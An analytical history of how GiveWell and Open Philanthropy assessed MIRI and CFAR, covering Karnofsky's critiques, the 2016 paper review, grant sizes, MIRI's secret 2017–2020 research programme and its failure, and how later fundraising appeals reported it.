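In an earlier GiveWell blog post, *Singularity Summit* (2010), Karnofsky wrote that the risks from AI were enormous and deserved serious discussion, but that the institute was not a strong opportunity for donors. A commenter raised the standard objection that human extinction puts so many lives at stake that ordinary charities can hardly compete with one that reduces the risk even slightly.

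Karnofsky accepted that this would be true of a charity that really does reduce the risk. But he doubted whether any proposal he had heard would reduce it by more than a negligible amount, and he compared giving on this basis to "Pascal's Mugging", a thought experiment in which a stranger promises an astronomically large reward for your wallet. The reward is so large that even a minute chance of receiving it seems to justify handing over the wallet.

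Nick Beckstead, who would lead Open Philanthropy's investigation of MIRI six years later, did not object to relying on small probabilities. A vote in a swing state has roughly a one in 10 million chance of deciding an American presidential election, and voting is still reasonable. An effort with the same chance of cutting extinction risk by one percentage point would cut it by one in a billion on average. With about seven billion people alive, that is equivalent to saving about seven lives, not counting future generations. Beckstead thought a lifetime of effective donations could plausibly achieve this much.

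Karnofsky replied that he too would pay to prevent a one-in-a-billion chance of a billion deaths, if he trusted the figure. He had no figure he trusted for the institute, only a sense that success was very unlikely. Beckstead answered that a person can be unsure of a probability and still be confident that it lies above some minimum, but Karnofsky wasn't confident of any minimum.

In 2011 he turned this into a statistical argument. A simple version shows how it works. Suppose that the value of charities follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Someone estimates that a particular charity is worth X, and the likely error in the estimate is also about X, because a wild claim is hard to check. Combining the two gives an expected value of

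X / (1 + X²)

A claimed value of 1 comes out at 0.5, 10 at about 0.1, and 100 at 0.01. Beyond a certain point, a bigger unsupported claim makes the charity look worse. Carl Shulman, who had written papers for the institute, objected that this result depends entirely on the bell curve, which treats extremely valuable charities as practically impossible before anyone looks at the evidence. With a distribution that makes extreme values more likely, the huge estimate can stay high. Karnofsky granted that the dispute over the right distribution was unresolved. His practical point still holds, because an organization can reduce the error in its estimate by producing evidence, and he went on to ask for some.

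### The critique of May 2012

Holden Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute* on LessWrong on 11 May 2012 to explain why GiveWell did not plan to recommend the institute. *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute critique* reprints the part on whether the institute was "the kind of organization we want to bet on". GiveWell normally judged charities by whether their programmes had worked before, but the institute was attempting something new. Karnofsky therefore thought he had to judge the competence of its people, and he warned that this might seem personal.

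Karnofsky wanted clear arguments, but he had found no clear response to his three basic objections in an enormous body of writing. He also wanted endorsements from impressive people. The institute's supporters pointed to Thiel and the inventor Ray Kurzweil, but he knew of no statement in which either agreed with its specific views, and he suspected from their talks that they disagreed. On-record statements from them would have shifted his opinion somewhat.

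Karnofsky also wanted the institute to test its abilities in practice, for example by developing harmless but commercially viable inventions. Its goals were either basic, such as a new website, or vague, such as publishing more papers, and he had never seen it say that it had missed one. Its staff and supporters seemed to believe that they were unusually rational, but the evidence was mostly Yudkowsky's essays about rationality. Karnofsky enjoyed the essays, but pointed out that someone can write well about basketball without being able to play it. The staff also seemed to spend most of their time on things other than AI or the theory of making it safe.

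Some of these tests are better than others. Karnofsky counted wealth and power among the best evidence of rationality, which puts people who take a subsistence salary to work on an unpopular problem at a disadvantage. Endorsements are also a weak test, because any new idea, right or wrong, is slow to win them. The request for goals that the institute could visibly miss is much harder to dismiss, since the institute could have met it easily and without convincing anyone of its views on AI.

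Karnofsky ended by arguing that people tend to overestimate a new organization's chances of success because they think of organizations they have heard of, which are mostly the effective ones. He would therefore have been extremely wary of funding a group that seemed incompetent, even if he had fully accepted its mission and known of nobody else pursuing it.

### The institute's replies

Muehlhauser had joined as an intern in April 2011 and become executive director in November. He replied that Karnofsky's objections were either correct, "especially re: past organizational competence", or incorrect but never answered by the institute in clear writing. He listed recent improvements, including a donor database and a strategic plan. Some were so basic that he traced them to *Nonprofit Kit for Dummies*. When he phoned the institute's advisers after his appointment, most told him that nobody there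 had asked for their advice before.

Yudkowsky commented that the improvements could not have happened without more funding than in earlier years. Muehlhauser publicly disagreed, listing changes that had cost very little and money the institute had spent on less useful things. Yudkowsky then clarified that he had meant donations kept the organization alive long enough to find Muehlhauser. He had known he could not run it himself, and the people he had hoped would run it had not succeeded. Another insider recalled that the scoring system for visiting fellows, some of whom were supposed to become the next managers, gave no points for noticing or fixing organizational problems. An annual review would probably have left out these details.

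The concession was also fairly easy for Muehlhauser to make, because the failures he admitted came before his tenure and made his own changes look better. Karnofsky had already expressed approval of the new leadership but said he would judge the institute by its record.

Karnofsky offered to read up to 50,000 words of authorized response. Muehlhauser submitted three pieces totalling 13,940 words: his list of improvements, his full reply, and a reply by Yudkowsky. In his full reply, he argued that safe superintelligent AI could protect humanity from every other danger, while preventing a pandemic, for instance, would only buy time until the next threat. He thought a ban on AI research would be very hard to enforce, because the research needs only computers and nobody can easily tell which programs are dangerous. The institute therefore had to offer something besides a ban, and he argued that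 it was doing work on the problem that others were not.

Karnofsky had suggested that developers could build AI as a tool that would present plans to people without acting on them. Yudkowsky replied that this would not make the underlying mathematics much easier to get right, and that an advanced system with subtly wrong goals could do great harm through advice that its users follow but do not fully understand. He had never claimed to be good at managing people, but he told readers that if his writings had not convinced them that he could pick good mathematical problems, they should probably fund CFAR instead.

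Karnofsky responded that the broader the institute's mission, the more impressive its team needed to be. One reader then asked him what an organization that passed his test would look like, and how likely it was to appear in the next five or ten years if the institute's donors saved their money for it. That is a good question, because the institute should be compared with real alternatives rather than an ideal one. Other readers were less patient with the institute. One thought most of its answers amounted to admitting it was bad and promising to improve.

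In December 2012 the institute sold the Singularity Summit, and in April 2013 it announced that it would do less public outreach and more mathematical research. Both changes are consistent with Karnofsky's complaint that its activities did not match its goals, although Muehlhauser's reforms had begun before the critique appeared.

### Open Philanthropy's review of 2016

By 2016 MIRI had a body of research that others could evaluate. Open Philanthropy chose five papers or results from the previous 18 months that MIRI considered noteworthy. It favoured work by newer staff, both to see what an additional hire might contribute and because older work might have involved Paul Christiano, one of its own technical advisers.

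Four of the five works dealt with logical uncertainty, the problem of assigning sensible probabilities to statements whose truth is fixed by logic but which nobody has had time to work out. For example, until someone computes a distant digit of pi, it is reasonable to give a probability of one in ten that it is 5. "Inductive Coherence" gave a method that respects logical relations, so that the probabilities of mutually exclusive claims never add to more than 1. "Asymptotic Convergence in Online Learning with Unbounded Delays" gave a method that learns patterns, such as how often each digit appears. The other two were an unfinished draft by Vadim Kosoy on "optimal predictors" and a new result called logical induction, which MIRI had not yet written up. The fifth work, by Benya Fallenstein and Ramana Kumar, was about how a system can reason reliably about systems like itself.

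The reviewers were Open Philanthropy's four technical advisers (Christiano, Jacob Steinhardt, Christopher Olah and Dario Amodei) and eight anonymous outsiders (seven computer science professors and one graduate student). Only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, the programme officer for AI risk, reviewed logical induction, because MIRI had asked Open Philanthropy to keep it confidential. Dewey also spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's agenda.

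Overall, the reviewers found the work "technically nontrivial, but unimpressive". Open Philanthropy summarized its advisers' view of the total output as equivalent to what an intelligent graduate student might produce in one to three years without supervision. The advisers generally doubted that solving the problems MIRI was working on would be crucial to making AI safe. They agreed strongly that the work was especially unlikely to help if transformative AI arrived within 20 years through deep learning. That reservation looks stronger now, because deep learning has driven most of the progress in AI in the ten years since.

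Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough for four to six more researchers, but gave $500,000 for one year, about a quarter of MIRI's budget. Its reasons for the grant mostly had little to do with the papers. It said the reviewers might be wrong, since few people were qualified to judge the research. It also credited MIRI with having described in detail the problem of giving AI human values as early as 2001, when hardly anyone else was discussing it, and with having helped to start other useful groups, including CFAR. Part of the money was a "participation grant" for the time MIRI's senior staff had spent on the review. Open Philanthropy thought there was a case for any sum from nothing to $1.5 million a year and picked the one that best signalled its attitude, so the size of the grant is poor evidence of how highly it valued the research.

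### MIRI's answer

MIRI (2016) announced the grant as its largest to date, called the reviews "generally negative" and linked to most of them. Soares considered the criticisms reasonable in general, but was more confident than the reviewers that the two papers on logical uncertainty were steps in the right direction, because they had led to logical induction. Logical induction both respected logic and learned patterns, although the simple methods for doing each had turned out to conflict.

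Before the reviews began, Beckstead asked Soares to predict their results. Soares (2016) published his forecasts in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project’s Anonymized Reviews of Three Recent MIRI Papers*. The table lists his probabilities for the outside reviewers beside Open Philanthropy's summary of how each paper fared.

| Paper | Bad | "Meh" | Good | Open Philanthropy's summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
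| Inductive Coherence | 20% | 60% | 20% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Asymptotic Convergence | 35% | 57% | 8% | Nontrivial but unimpressive |
| Optimal Predictors (draft) | 40% | 35% | 25% | Very mixed |
| Proof-Producing Reflection | 25% | 65% | 10% | Technically impressive |

Soares correctly predicted that most reviews would be lukewarm. He had given the best-received paper only a 10 percent chance of a good reception, though a single outside reviewer is a weak test.

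MIRI had also predicted that reviewers would be hard to impress in the time available whether or not it had made real progress. This matters because of how evidence works:

odds of real progress after the reviews = odds before × (chance of poor reviews if there was progress ÷ chance of poor reviews if there was none)

If poor reviews were equally likely in both cases, the fraction is 1 and the reviews should change nobody's mind. Soares's forecasts can't be used to calculate the fraction, because they give only the overall chance of each verdict. A critic on the Effective Altruism Forum replied that if neither professors nor Dewey, who had worked with MIRI before, could see the value of the research after all that effort, the most likely explanation was that it had little. The critic added that supposing they had all failed to understand it made MIRI look more like a mystical tradition than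 a research group. Soares took some of the blame. A summary Dewey wrote halfway through the process showed that he had come away with quite different ideas from the ones Soares thought he had explained.

MIRI also disputed the choice of papers. Soares had counted the two papers on logical uncertainty as one result and had proposed another paper, on a problem in game theory, which he gave at least a 40 percent chance of a good review. Open Philanthropy left that paper out because it did not meet other criteria. The selection probably made the outside verdict somewhat harsher, but a different one would not have changed the advisers' doubts about whether the agenda mattered for AI safety.

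The deepest disagreement was about what good work in the field looks like. An outside reviewer of "Inductive Coherence", who had also glanced at two or three other MIRI papers, thought MIRI's staff were smart but had "no real computer science sensibilities". Another complained that a method which enumerates proofs would take exponential time. Soares answered that MIRI was not looking for practical algorithms, and that a method that can be computed, however slowly, was progress because the existing ideal theories of reasoning can't be computed at all. Yudkowsky had written before the reviews that wherever MIRI's mathematics looked hard, "we're flailing around". He expected useful solutions to have such simple cores that a reviewer would think anyone could have found them. He may be right, but a funder who accepts this can no longer count either difficult or easy results against MIRI. One of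 Open Philanthropy's reviewers pointed out on the forum that the reviewers had assessed more than difficulty. An outside professor had asked why the properties in "Inductive Coherence" were the right ones to study, and thought the authors had lost sight of their own motivation.

MIRI could count its papers in an annual review, but it could not provide independent expert opinion. Open Philanthropy also learned how much money MIRI could use. Soares said that with a budget of $3–4 million a year and two years of reserves, he would put no more time into fundraising.

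MIRI opened its 2016 fundraiser later that month and missed every target. The forum critic suspected that the review had made donors less enthusiastic. Soares worried that donors might be relying on Open Philanthropy to fund MIRI, or taking the grant as a sign that they should give less. No one could separate these effects. Beckstead and Dewey themselves listed MIRI among ten reasonably strong options for individual donors that winter.

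### Why the later grants were larger

| Date | Grant | Period | Per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2016 | $500,000 | 1 year | $500,000 |
| October 2017 | $3,750,000 | 3 years | $1,250,000 |
| February 2019 | $2,652,500 | 2 years | $1,326,250 |
| February 2020 | $7,703,750 | 2 years | $3,851,875 |

In 2016 Open Philanthropy planned to reassess MIRI more deeply after two years, and expected to end its support within three years unless it saw a stronger case for the research. After 14 months it more than doubled its annual support, giving two main reasons. A machine learning researcher with an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety had written a very positive review of logical induction, the result that none of the outside reviewers had seen. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field, so a large one to MIRI would no longer look like a special endorsement.

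Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, given the balance of its advisers' opinion. Three months before the grant, Dewey had published an essay explaining why he found other approaches more promising. Open Philanthropy claimed only that the one enthusiastic review made it much more credible that MIRI's research had "a nontrivial chance of turning out to be extremely valuable". One such review after a dozen cooler ones would normally count for little, because a funder that keeps looking for reviewers will eventually find an enthusiastic one. But for this narrower claim, one excellent judge who sees something in the work can matter more than the average opinion. The argument resembles the one Karnofsky had resisted in 2010, except that an expert's judgement now gave the small chance some support. Karnofsky's view of MIRI had also changed by then, as he had explained in 2016.

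The 2019 and 2020 grants came about differently, with the Committee for Effective Altruism Support setting the amounts, as it did for 80,000 Hours and the Centre for Effective Altruism. The 2019 grant added to the 2017 grant, which still had more than a year to run. Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute* (2019) gives the amount as $2,652,500, which is safer than the $2,112,500 in Timelines' chronology because it comes from the funder. Of the $7.7 million granted in 2020, Good Ventures paid $6.24 million and Ben Delo, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency exchange BitMEX, paid $1.46 million.

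## How MIRI promised research results and later judged them

While Open Philanthropy was increasing its grants, MIRI was building a research programme that outsiders could not inspect. MIRI announced the programme in 2017, concluded in 2020 that it had largely failed, and has mentioned it less and less since. Donors could follow the hiring and spending fairly closely during those years, but they had to take MIRI's word for how the research was going.

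### The 2017 appeal

In its December 2017 appeal, MIRI told donors that it was starting to explore new research directions alongside its older mathematical work, which it calls agent foundations. It gave few details but said it wanted to test some ideas by building software, so it needed programmers as well as mathematicians. It aimed to hire "around ten new research staff over the next two years". If it succeeded, it expected its annual spending to almost double by 2019, from about $1.9 million.

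A donor could check these figures later. MIRI also noted in a footnote that more research staff than usual had left that year, which was a reason to doubt the hiring goal. But it set no comparable goal for the research. In another footnote, it warned that "experiment" means "most things tried don't work", and that it did not want readers to expect immediate success. The warning was honest, and MIRI deserves credit for it in light of what happened. But it also left donors unable to tell what would count as failure or when to conclude that the research had failed.

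MIRI explained how its research was supposed to help. Its explanation started from a good long-term future and worked backwards to what people could do now. Developers of powerful AI would need to understand how their systems solved problems, so they would need designs that people can understand, which MIRI's research would help them find. MIRI planned to share new insights with leading developers, but within a year it had become much more reluctant to share anything.

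### What the research was for

Soares (2018) gave a fuller account in *2018 Update* on 22 November 2018. He called the aim of the research "deconfusion", or becoming able to "think about a given topic without continuously accidentally spouting nonsense". He gave the example of infinity, which confused even the best mathematicians of 1700 when they tried to subtract it from both sides of an equation. Later mathematicians, including Georg Cantor, worked out clear concepts that students can now learn. Soares thought that ideas such as "optimization", or "aiming" a machine at a goal, were still confused, and that developers would need clear versions of them to build safe AI.

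The most ambitious part of the programme was a search for an alternative to gradient descent, the method behind modern machine learning. Gradient descent reduces a system's errors by adjusting the numbers inside it a little at a time. It can produce very capable systems, but even the people who train them don't really understand how they work. MIRI wanted a method that was as broadly useful but produced systems people could understand from the start. It didn't expect the new method to be as fast. MIRI also wanted to find out which parts of thinking could be made transparent, and to run experiments on deeper alignment problems than anyone had yet implemented on a computer.

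Soares wrote that "none of us expect this research to die soon", and that some of his colleagues thought it might eventually help with every basic problem in alignment. He considered it "very possible" that MIRI, with enough good engineers, would clear up enough confusion in time.

Soares also admitted that outsiders would find it hard to see progress. Most would regard the work as having no practical interest, and the case for it rested mainly on abstract arguments, with little support from working demonstrations. MIRI relied on its own "long-term models of what sorts of short-term feats indicate progress". Soares did not list those feats, though a list would have been very useful to donors, and MIRI could probably have published one without revealing how it hoped to achieve them.

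Soares made another claim that was easier to check. He said he had found a solution to the original version of the "tiling agents" problem while working on the new programme. The problem is roughly about how an AI system can trust a successor that it builds. He said a paper would be out "soon. Or, at least, eventually." In May 2019 MIRI still described the paper as forthcoming, and it does not appear among the main publications MIRI listed for 2019 or 2020.

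### Why MIRI stopped publishing most of its work

In the same update, Soares defended the nondisclosed-by-default policy, under which staff needed a specific reason to publish a result. That reason would usually be an expected benefit to safety.

MIRI's main safety reason for withholding results was that a clearer understanding of how to make AI safe might also help people make it more powerful. Soares compared two kinds of discovery, using interval arithmetic and probability theory as examples. Interval arithmetic calculates with upper and lower bounds instead of single numbers, to show how large an error could be. It doesn't speed up any calculation, and Soares thought MIRI should publish discoveries like that as widely as possible. Probability theory can't recognize a cat in a picture on its own, but researchers relied on it to develop the machine learning systems that can. Soares couldn't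 tell in advance which kind MIRI would make and thought it might take years to find out, so he preferred to wait before publishing.

He accepted that this worry would matter less if powerful AI was close, because people would have little time to turn MIRI's ideas into more capable systems. But MIRI's staff disagreed about how close it was, and he didn't want a policy that was safe only if powerful AI arrived soon.

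The second reason was about the researchers' own thinking. Soares reported that he and others shied away from ideas when they had not yet worked out whether those ideas could be dangerous. Researchers said they could think more freely at MIRI's closed retreats, where everyone knew that nothing they said would be shared outside. Self-reports like these are weak evidence, but it is hard to see how anyone could have got better evidence.

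The remaining reasons had less to do with danger. Writing for outsiders takes time, and Soares doubted that they would gain much from half-formed ideas. He compared these to the notebooks of the physicist Michael Faraday, which most scientists could ignore until James Clerk Maxwell turned their contents into a few equations. MIRI also expected to work faster "if we aren't feeling pressure to justify our intuitions to wide audiences". This last reason should have worried donors most, because that pressure also keeps an organization from fooling itself.

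Soares also wrote that the policy would make it harder for MIRI to recruit, to help other researchers and to get useful criticism, and that keeping secrets would take effort. It would also be "harder for prospective donors to know whether our work is worth supporting". He expected MIRI to face most of these drawbacks in full, and said they were why it had not adopted the policy years earlier. The policy now seemed workable partly because donations in 2017 had helped make money less of a constraint.

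Four days later, MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) linked to the update and announced that the year's fundraiser had begun. Anyone who followed the link could read about the drawback for donors before giving.

After this, donors had four kinds of evidence: hiring figures, spending figures, the research MIRI still published, and the word of people who had seen the unpublished work. Soares quoted one of these people, Anna Salamon, a MIRI board member and the president of CFAR. She said that without the concept of deconfusion MIRI's efforts would strike her "as mostly inane", but that with it they looked like a direct attempt at the critical problem. Support from a board member is some evidence, but much weaker than support from a qualified outsider.

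In 2016 MIRI had shown Open Philanthropy an unpublished result in confidence. It could have reached a similar compromise on the new programme by asking a few trusted outsiders to examine it and publish only their verdict. This would have taken staff time, and the 2016 review had shown how easily capable reviewers could misunderstand MIRI's aims. Even so, donors would have learned more from a verdict than from a hiring count. Soares did raise the possibility of sharing findings with selected groups, but he was thinking of people who might use the research and did not mention donors.

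### What readers and donors objected to

*On MIRI's new research directions* (Bensinger, 2018) linked to the update on LessWrong and received twelve comments. Several readers sympathized with the secrecy policy. One saw the same problem in biosecurity, where people avoid discussing how to prevent an attack in case they give someone the idea. Another thought secrecy was "a very bad strategy" for building the field, but made sense for an organization that had chosen to focus entirely on research.

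The objections were mostly about the effect on researchers outside MIRI. One reader pointed out that a talented student who might join MIRI in five years would want to prepare by reading its current work, and suggested posting rough notes once MIRI was confident they were safe. A doctoral student worried about spending years on a dissertation that repeated what MIRI already knew. Someone else argued that several independent teams are less likely to miss the same flaw, so some duplication may be useful, though the teams would eventually have to compare results.

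One commenter doubted the central idea, arguing that any system that can recognize cats will be very complicated, so a different kind of model may not be much easier to understand. This was a serious objection to the most ambitious part of the programme, and MIRI could not have answered it fully without describing the work.

None of the twelve comments raised the problem for donors, but donors raised it themselves about a year later. When MIRI reviewed its disappointing 2019 fundraiser, it reported that several donors either disagreed with the policy or felt they lacked the information to compare MIRI with other organizations. Open Philanthropy made its largest grant to MIRI soon afterwards, so the policy did not put off every funder.

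A further objection is that secrecy hides failures as well as successes. *A quick list of some problems in AI alignment as a field*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, calls MIRI's secrecy understandable but says that in some areas "nobody really knows what they've tried", or why it did or didn't work. Other researchers could waste time on the same dead ends. The objection is stronger once a project has failed, because publishing an approach that didn't work is usually less dangerous, though part of it might still help someone build more capable systems.

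### The review of 2018

MIRI's review of 2018, published in May 2019, described progress on the new directions as "steady and significant, in line with our high expectations", and in the same sentence as "significantly slower than we'd like". It attributed the slow pace partly to the usual difficulties of writing software. The two descriptions are compatible if MIRI had expected to be dissatisfied with the pace, but they give a donor very little basis for judging the progress, because they support both a hopeful and a pessimistic reading.

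MIRI was much more precise about its published work. A year earlier, Scott Garrabrant, who led the agent foundations research, had predicted how much progress it would make in each of five areas. He now rated the actual progress on the same scale, where 1 meant limited progress, 2 weak to modest, and 3 modest.

| Area of published research | Predicted | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Decision theory | 3 | 2 |
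| Embedded world-models (how a system can understand a world that contains it) | 3 | 1 |
| Robust delegation (how a system can hand tasks to another safely) | 2 | 1 |
| Subsystem alignment (how to stop parts of a system pursuing their own goals) | 2 | 2 |
| Other | 2 | 2 |

Three of the five predictions were too high and none was too low. Organizations rarely publish such scorecards. MIRI cautioned, with good reason, that this one was a poor guide to overall progress, because a larger share of the research had gone unpublished than Garrabrant expected.

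MIRI then announced that it would register no predictions for 2019, because it could not tell how much of its work it would publish. The policy had so ended the only numerical check that MIRI offered on its research. But Garrabrant and Soares could have predicted progress on all the research, published or not, and released only the numbers. Readers would still have had to trust them to score themselves fairly, as in 2018, but could have compared the later scores with an early forecast.

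Hiring had been slow. In its November 2018 appeal, MIRI had reported two new research staff and called the goal of ten "doable (though ambitious)". By May it had three, including Edward Kmett, a well-known Haskell programmer, and now considered six to eight the most likely total by the end of 2019. MIRI had spent just over $3.75 million in 2018, about a third more than it had forecast in the 2017 appeal.

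### "Steady progress" and disappointment

Hiring had recovered by December 2019, when MIRI (2019) reported in its fundraising appeal that it had added eight research staff in two years, including one on a six-month trial. A ninth was due to start in February and bring the team to 20, close to the original goal. The appeal opened by thanking donors for helping MIRI "double the size" of the research team, which slightly overstated the growth, since the same figures imply that the team had grown from 11 to 19.

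MIRI had also spent far more than planned. It put its 2019 spending at around $6 million, above the top of the range it had given a year earlier.

The appeal quoted Soares as saying that research progress had been "slower than expected", but that he had "a sense of steady progress" because he felt less confused each week. For example, he and his colleagues might notice that one branch of mathematics was the right tool for three problems that had looked unrelated. He was disappointed by how much time had gone into "deconfusing myself and shoring up my frameworks", and had expected "more exciting results sooner".

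A year earlier, deconfusion had been the purpose of the research, and Soares had written that results excited MIRI according to how much confusion they removed. By December 2019 he was treating deconfusion as preparation for results that had not yet arrived. The two positions can be reconciled, because MIRI always expected clear thinking to lead to safer AI eventually. But feeling less confused is a poor measure of progress, since people can feel that way while going in the wrong direction. At MIRI, the feeling lasted until fairly shortly before the organization gave up on the programme as its main effort.

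Soares also expected exciting results on the main obstacles in alignment "reasonably soon", and from inside the project he thought MIRI was "on a productive track". MIRI remained optimistic that more researchers would speed things up, and planned to hire about ten more by the end of 2021. Outsiders could not test whether the track was productive, and "reasonably soon" is not a date, but MIRI answered the question fairly clearly in the following year's update.

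MIRI was open about the disappointment when it had something to lose, posting the same text on the Effective Altruism Forum during the campaign so donors could read it before they gave. The admission came late in a long post, after the new staff, the budget and the workshops, and among optimistic statements. Still, nobody outside would have noticed if MIRI had left it out, and an organization that cared only about reaching its $1 million target would have done so.

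### "Largely failed"

In its December 2020 update, MIRI (2020) reported "limited progress" on the research that had most excited its leaders. Soares wrote that the project "has, at this point, largely failed", and that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. He did not know whether the cause was MIRI's execution, the difficulty of the subject, or the underlying theory. Slow progress was part of the problem, because he thought the field was working to a deadline and a slow project was worth abandoning even if it might eventually have succeeded.

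The qualifier "largely" mattered because some staff, including Soares, still had some hope for the theory. Some tried to rescue the work, others moved to new experiments, and others left MIRI. The update did not give the number who left or the new size of the team, although every report since 2017 had prominently featured hiring totals. MIRI had no replacement for the programme. It was looking for new strategies but remained pessimistic about most of what other groups were doing.

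The update was good self-criticism in some ways. MIRI recalled its 2017 goals and repeated its 2019 statements about steady progress and disappointing results, so readers could see how its view had changed without searching old posts. But it left out Soares's prediction that exciting results would come reasonably soon. It also didn't describe what the researchers had built or which experiments had gone badly, so readers could learn little from the project's failure. MIRI did describe some of its published research, such as a new framework for thinking about agents, but warned that this was not representative of the whole.

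| Year | Forecast in December 2017 | Latest earlier forecast | Actual spending | Research staff added since December 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $2.8M | $3.5M | Just over $3.75M | 3 |
| 2019 | $3.5M | $4.4M–$5.5M | Around $6M | 8 |
| 2020 | None | $6.4M–$7.4M | Slightly above $7.4M | Not given |

These figures add up to about $17 million over three years. MIRI blamed most of the extra spending in 2020 on the pandemic, which had led it to move staff to the countryside. The failed programme was MIRI's largest project but far from its only one. None of these updates gives the programme's share of the total, so a donor can't calculate what it cost.

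MIRI did not run a fundraiser that winter. It explained that it had already received strong support that year and that its research was in transition, so "we'll wait to make our case to donors when our plans are more solid". Open Philanthropy had made its largest grant to MIRI in February, two months after Soares predicted exciting results and ten months before MIRI admitted the failure. A suspicious reader might think that MIRI admitted it only once the admission could do little damage.

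But MIRI's explanation is plausible. Asking for money without a plan is difficult, and donors had already given MIRI about $6.4 million that year. It had also admitted its disappointment during the previous winter's appeal, when saying nothing would have raised more money. There is no sign that Soares had already given up on the programme in February, and the update attributes the change of mind to further work during 2020. The timing shows at most that MIRI was under less financial pressure when it was most candid. It did not run another appeal until 2025, when it had a new strategy and a bestselling book, so it never had to ask for money while the failure was its latest news.

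### The change of strategy in 2024

MIRI spent 2021 and 2022 looking for better plans, supporting its older research on a smaller scale, and debating others in the field. Early in 2024 its new chief executive, Malo Bourgon, announced that policy and communications would probably take priority over research. MIRI would try to persuade governments to agree to halt progress towards AI smarter than humans.

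Bourgon gave two main reasons. The first was that MIRI had become less hopeful that anyone would find a technical solution in time. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had impressed some of its staff more than they expected, and in a poll in autumn 2023 the median MIRI researcher expected human-level AI within nine years. The second was that MIRI had become more hopeful that the public and politicians would listen. An article by Yudkowsky in *Time* had been the magazine's most-read page for a week, and Bourgon had attended a forum in the US Senate where the majority leader asked participants how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe. He still thought the new plan would very probably fail, but considered the alternatives even less promising.

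One dissenter argued in a footnote that research was MIRI's greater strength in the medium to long term, and that it should concentrate on technical work that regulators could use. Organizations rarely include such disagreement in their own strategy announcements. Readers on the Effective Altruism Forum mostly welcomed the change and praised MIRI's humility. One asked how confident MIRI was that a research organization could make a difference in policy. The question was reasonable, since MIRI had recruited its staff largely for mathematics and programming.

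In a short history, Bourgon described the programme of 2017 to 2020 in one line, as a set of "engineering-heavy" research directions, and then quoted Soares's verdict that it had largely failed. He left out the possible causes, including Soares's suggestion that MIRI might have carried out the work badly. That suggestion mattered to anyone deciding whether to trust the same leaders with a new plan.

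### How the failure faded from later accounts

In its update at the end of 2024, MIRI no longer mentioned the programme separately. It wrote that alignment research, "both at MIRI and in the larger field", had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster", and that it had begun to scale back its own research in late 2020 and 2021. This may well be true, but it describes a problem across the field, whereas in 2020 MIRI had said that one of its own projects had failed, perhaps through its own fault.

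A reader complained that the update had "barely any details" about what MIRI had done that year, and asked why donors should choose it over other groups. A member of the communications team agreed that the post gave few details, and said much of the year had gone into hiring and preparing new projects. They added that it would be reasonable for donors to wait until MIRI made a proper request for money.

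That request came a year later, in MIRI's 2025 appeal. MIRI covered its two decades of technical research in one sentence and did not report how that research had turned out. The only trace of the failed programme was in a footnote about spending, which gave the highest annual figure as $7.7 million, in 2020, "when our team was at its largest", and the lowest as $5.4 million, in 2022, "after scaling back". Readers who already knew about the failure could connect it to these figures. In its June 2026 recap of the campaign, MIRI mentioned only that its strategy "has changed significantly" since 2019.

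The simplest explanation is that the research had become less relevant. MIRI was raising money for communications and policy work, and few new donors would want a long history of an abandoned project. Describing the failure would even have helped its case, because its new strategy is based on the belief that technical research won't succeed in time, and MIRI could have offered its own experience as evidence.

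It would also have reminded donors that MIRI's leaders had been confident about a large project and wrong. A donor considering another set of untested plans needed that information more than most of what the appeal did include. I think both explanations are probably partly true, and nothing MIRI has published shows which mattered more.

### Was it the right bet?

During the 2025 appeal, a reader on the Effective Altruism Forum asked MIRI which of its past projects had been great successes, which had been justifiable failures, and what they showed about its ability to carry out new ones. A MIRI employee, giving a personal opinion, named agent foundations and the book as the successes. The employee's example of a justifiable failure was "the research push of 2020/2021", which the employee said had produced essentially nothing but was "absolutely the right bet". The employee described it as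 an ambitious project with many staff that did not work out, so it is almost certainly the programme that began in 2017, although the dates don't quite match.

This account of the outcome was franker than anything in the appeal itself, and it appeared only because a reader asked. The employee also thought people blamed secrecy too much for the lack of information about MIRI, which had other reasons for not publishing full lists of its work and budgets. MIRI wanted to be free to try unusual projects, each with a small chance of success, without justifying every one in detail, and it accepted that donors who wanted a specific product should probably give elsewhere. If the employee was right, donors would have lacked much of the same information even without the nondisclosure policy.

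A research programme that will probably fail can still be worth funding if success would be valuable enough compared with other uses of the money. If MIRI had given this programme a 10 percent chance of success, its failure would tell us very little about MIRI's judgement. But this defence requires an estimate made before the result was known, because otherwise an organization could use it to excuse any failure. MIRI published no such estimate for this programme.

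The employee also said that MIRI seemed "pretty calibrated" when its staff estimated a project's chances, meaning that about 30 percent of projects given a 30 percent chance succeed. There is little public evidence for this. Garrabrant's predictions for 2018 were too high in three of five areas, though the growth in unpublished work may explain that. In 2019 Soares expected exciting results, but they had not come by the time he gave up on the project as his main focus. MIRI may have better private estimates, but donors can't check them.

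## How CFAR's donors affected what it said about itself

MIRI found some of its staff through CFAR's workshops, and many of CFAR's donors gave for that reason. CFAR described its purpose differently in 2012, 2016, 2019 and 2025. Anna Salamon, who co-founded CFAR and is again its executive director, has since written about where the money came from and how she used to handle criticism. Readers can compare her account with what CFAR published at the time.

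### From rationality to AI safety

CFAR's interest in AI is older than most of its funding. In April 2011, before CFAR had a name, Salamon advertised a "Mini-camp on Rationality, Awesomeness, and Existential Risk". The next spring she advertised three more as "Minicamps on Rationality and Awesomeness", according to the references in Timelines' chronology. It isn't clear why she dropped existential risk from the title, though the new one may have suited a broader public. For the next few years CFAR was officially "cause-neutral", meaning it taught people to think better without telling them which problem to work on.

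In July 2016 Open Philanthropy gave CFAR $1,035,000 over two years, but wrote that it had "some doubts about CFAR's management and operations". It had seen little improvement in the previous two years. The one possible exception was a 2015 summer programme that had been fairly successful at recruiting staff for MIRI, so CFAR could now see which part of its work a major funder liked best.

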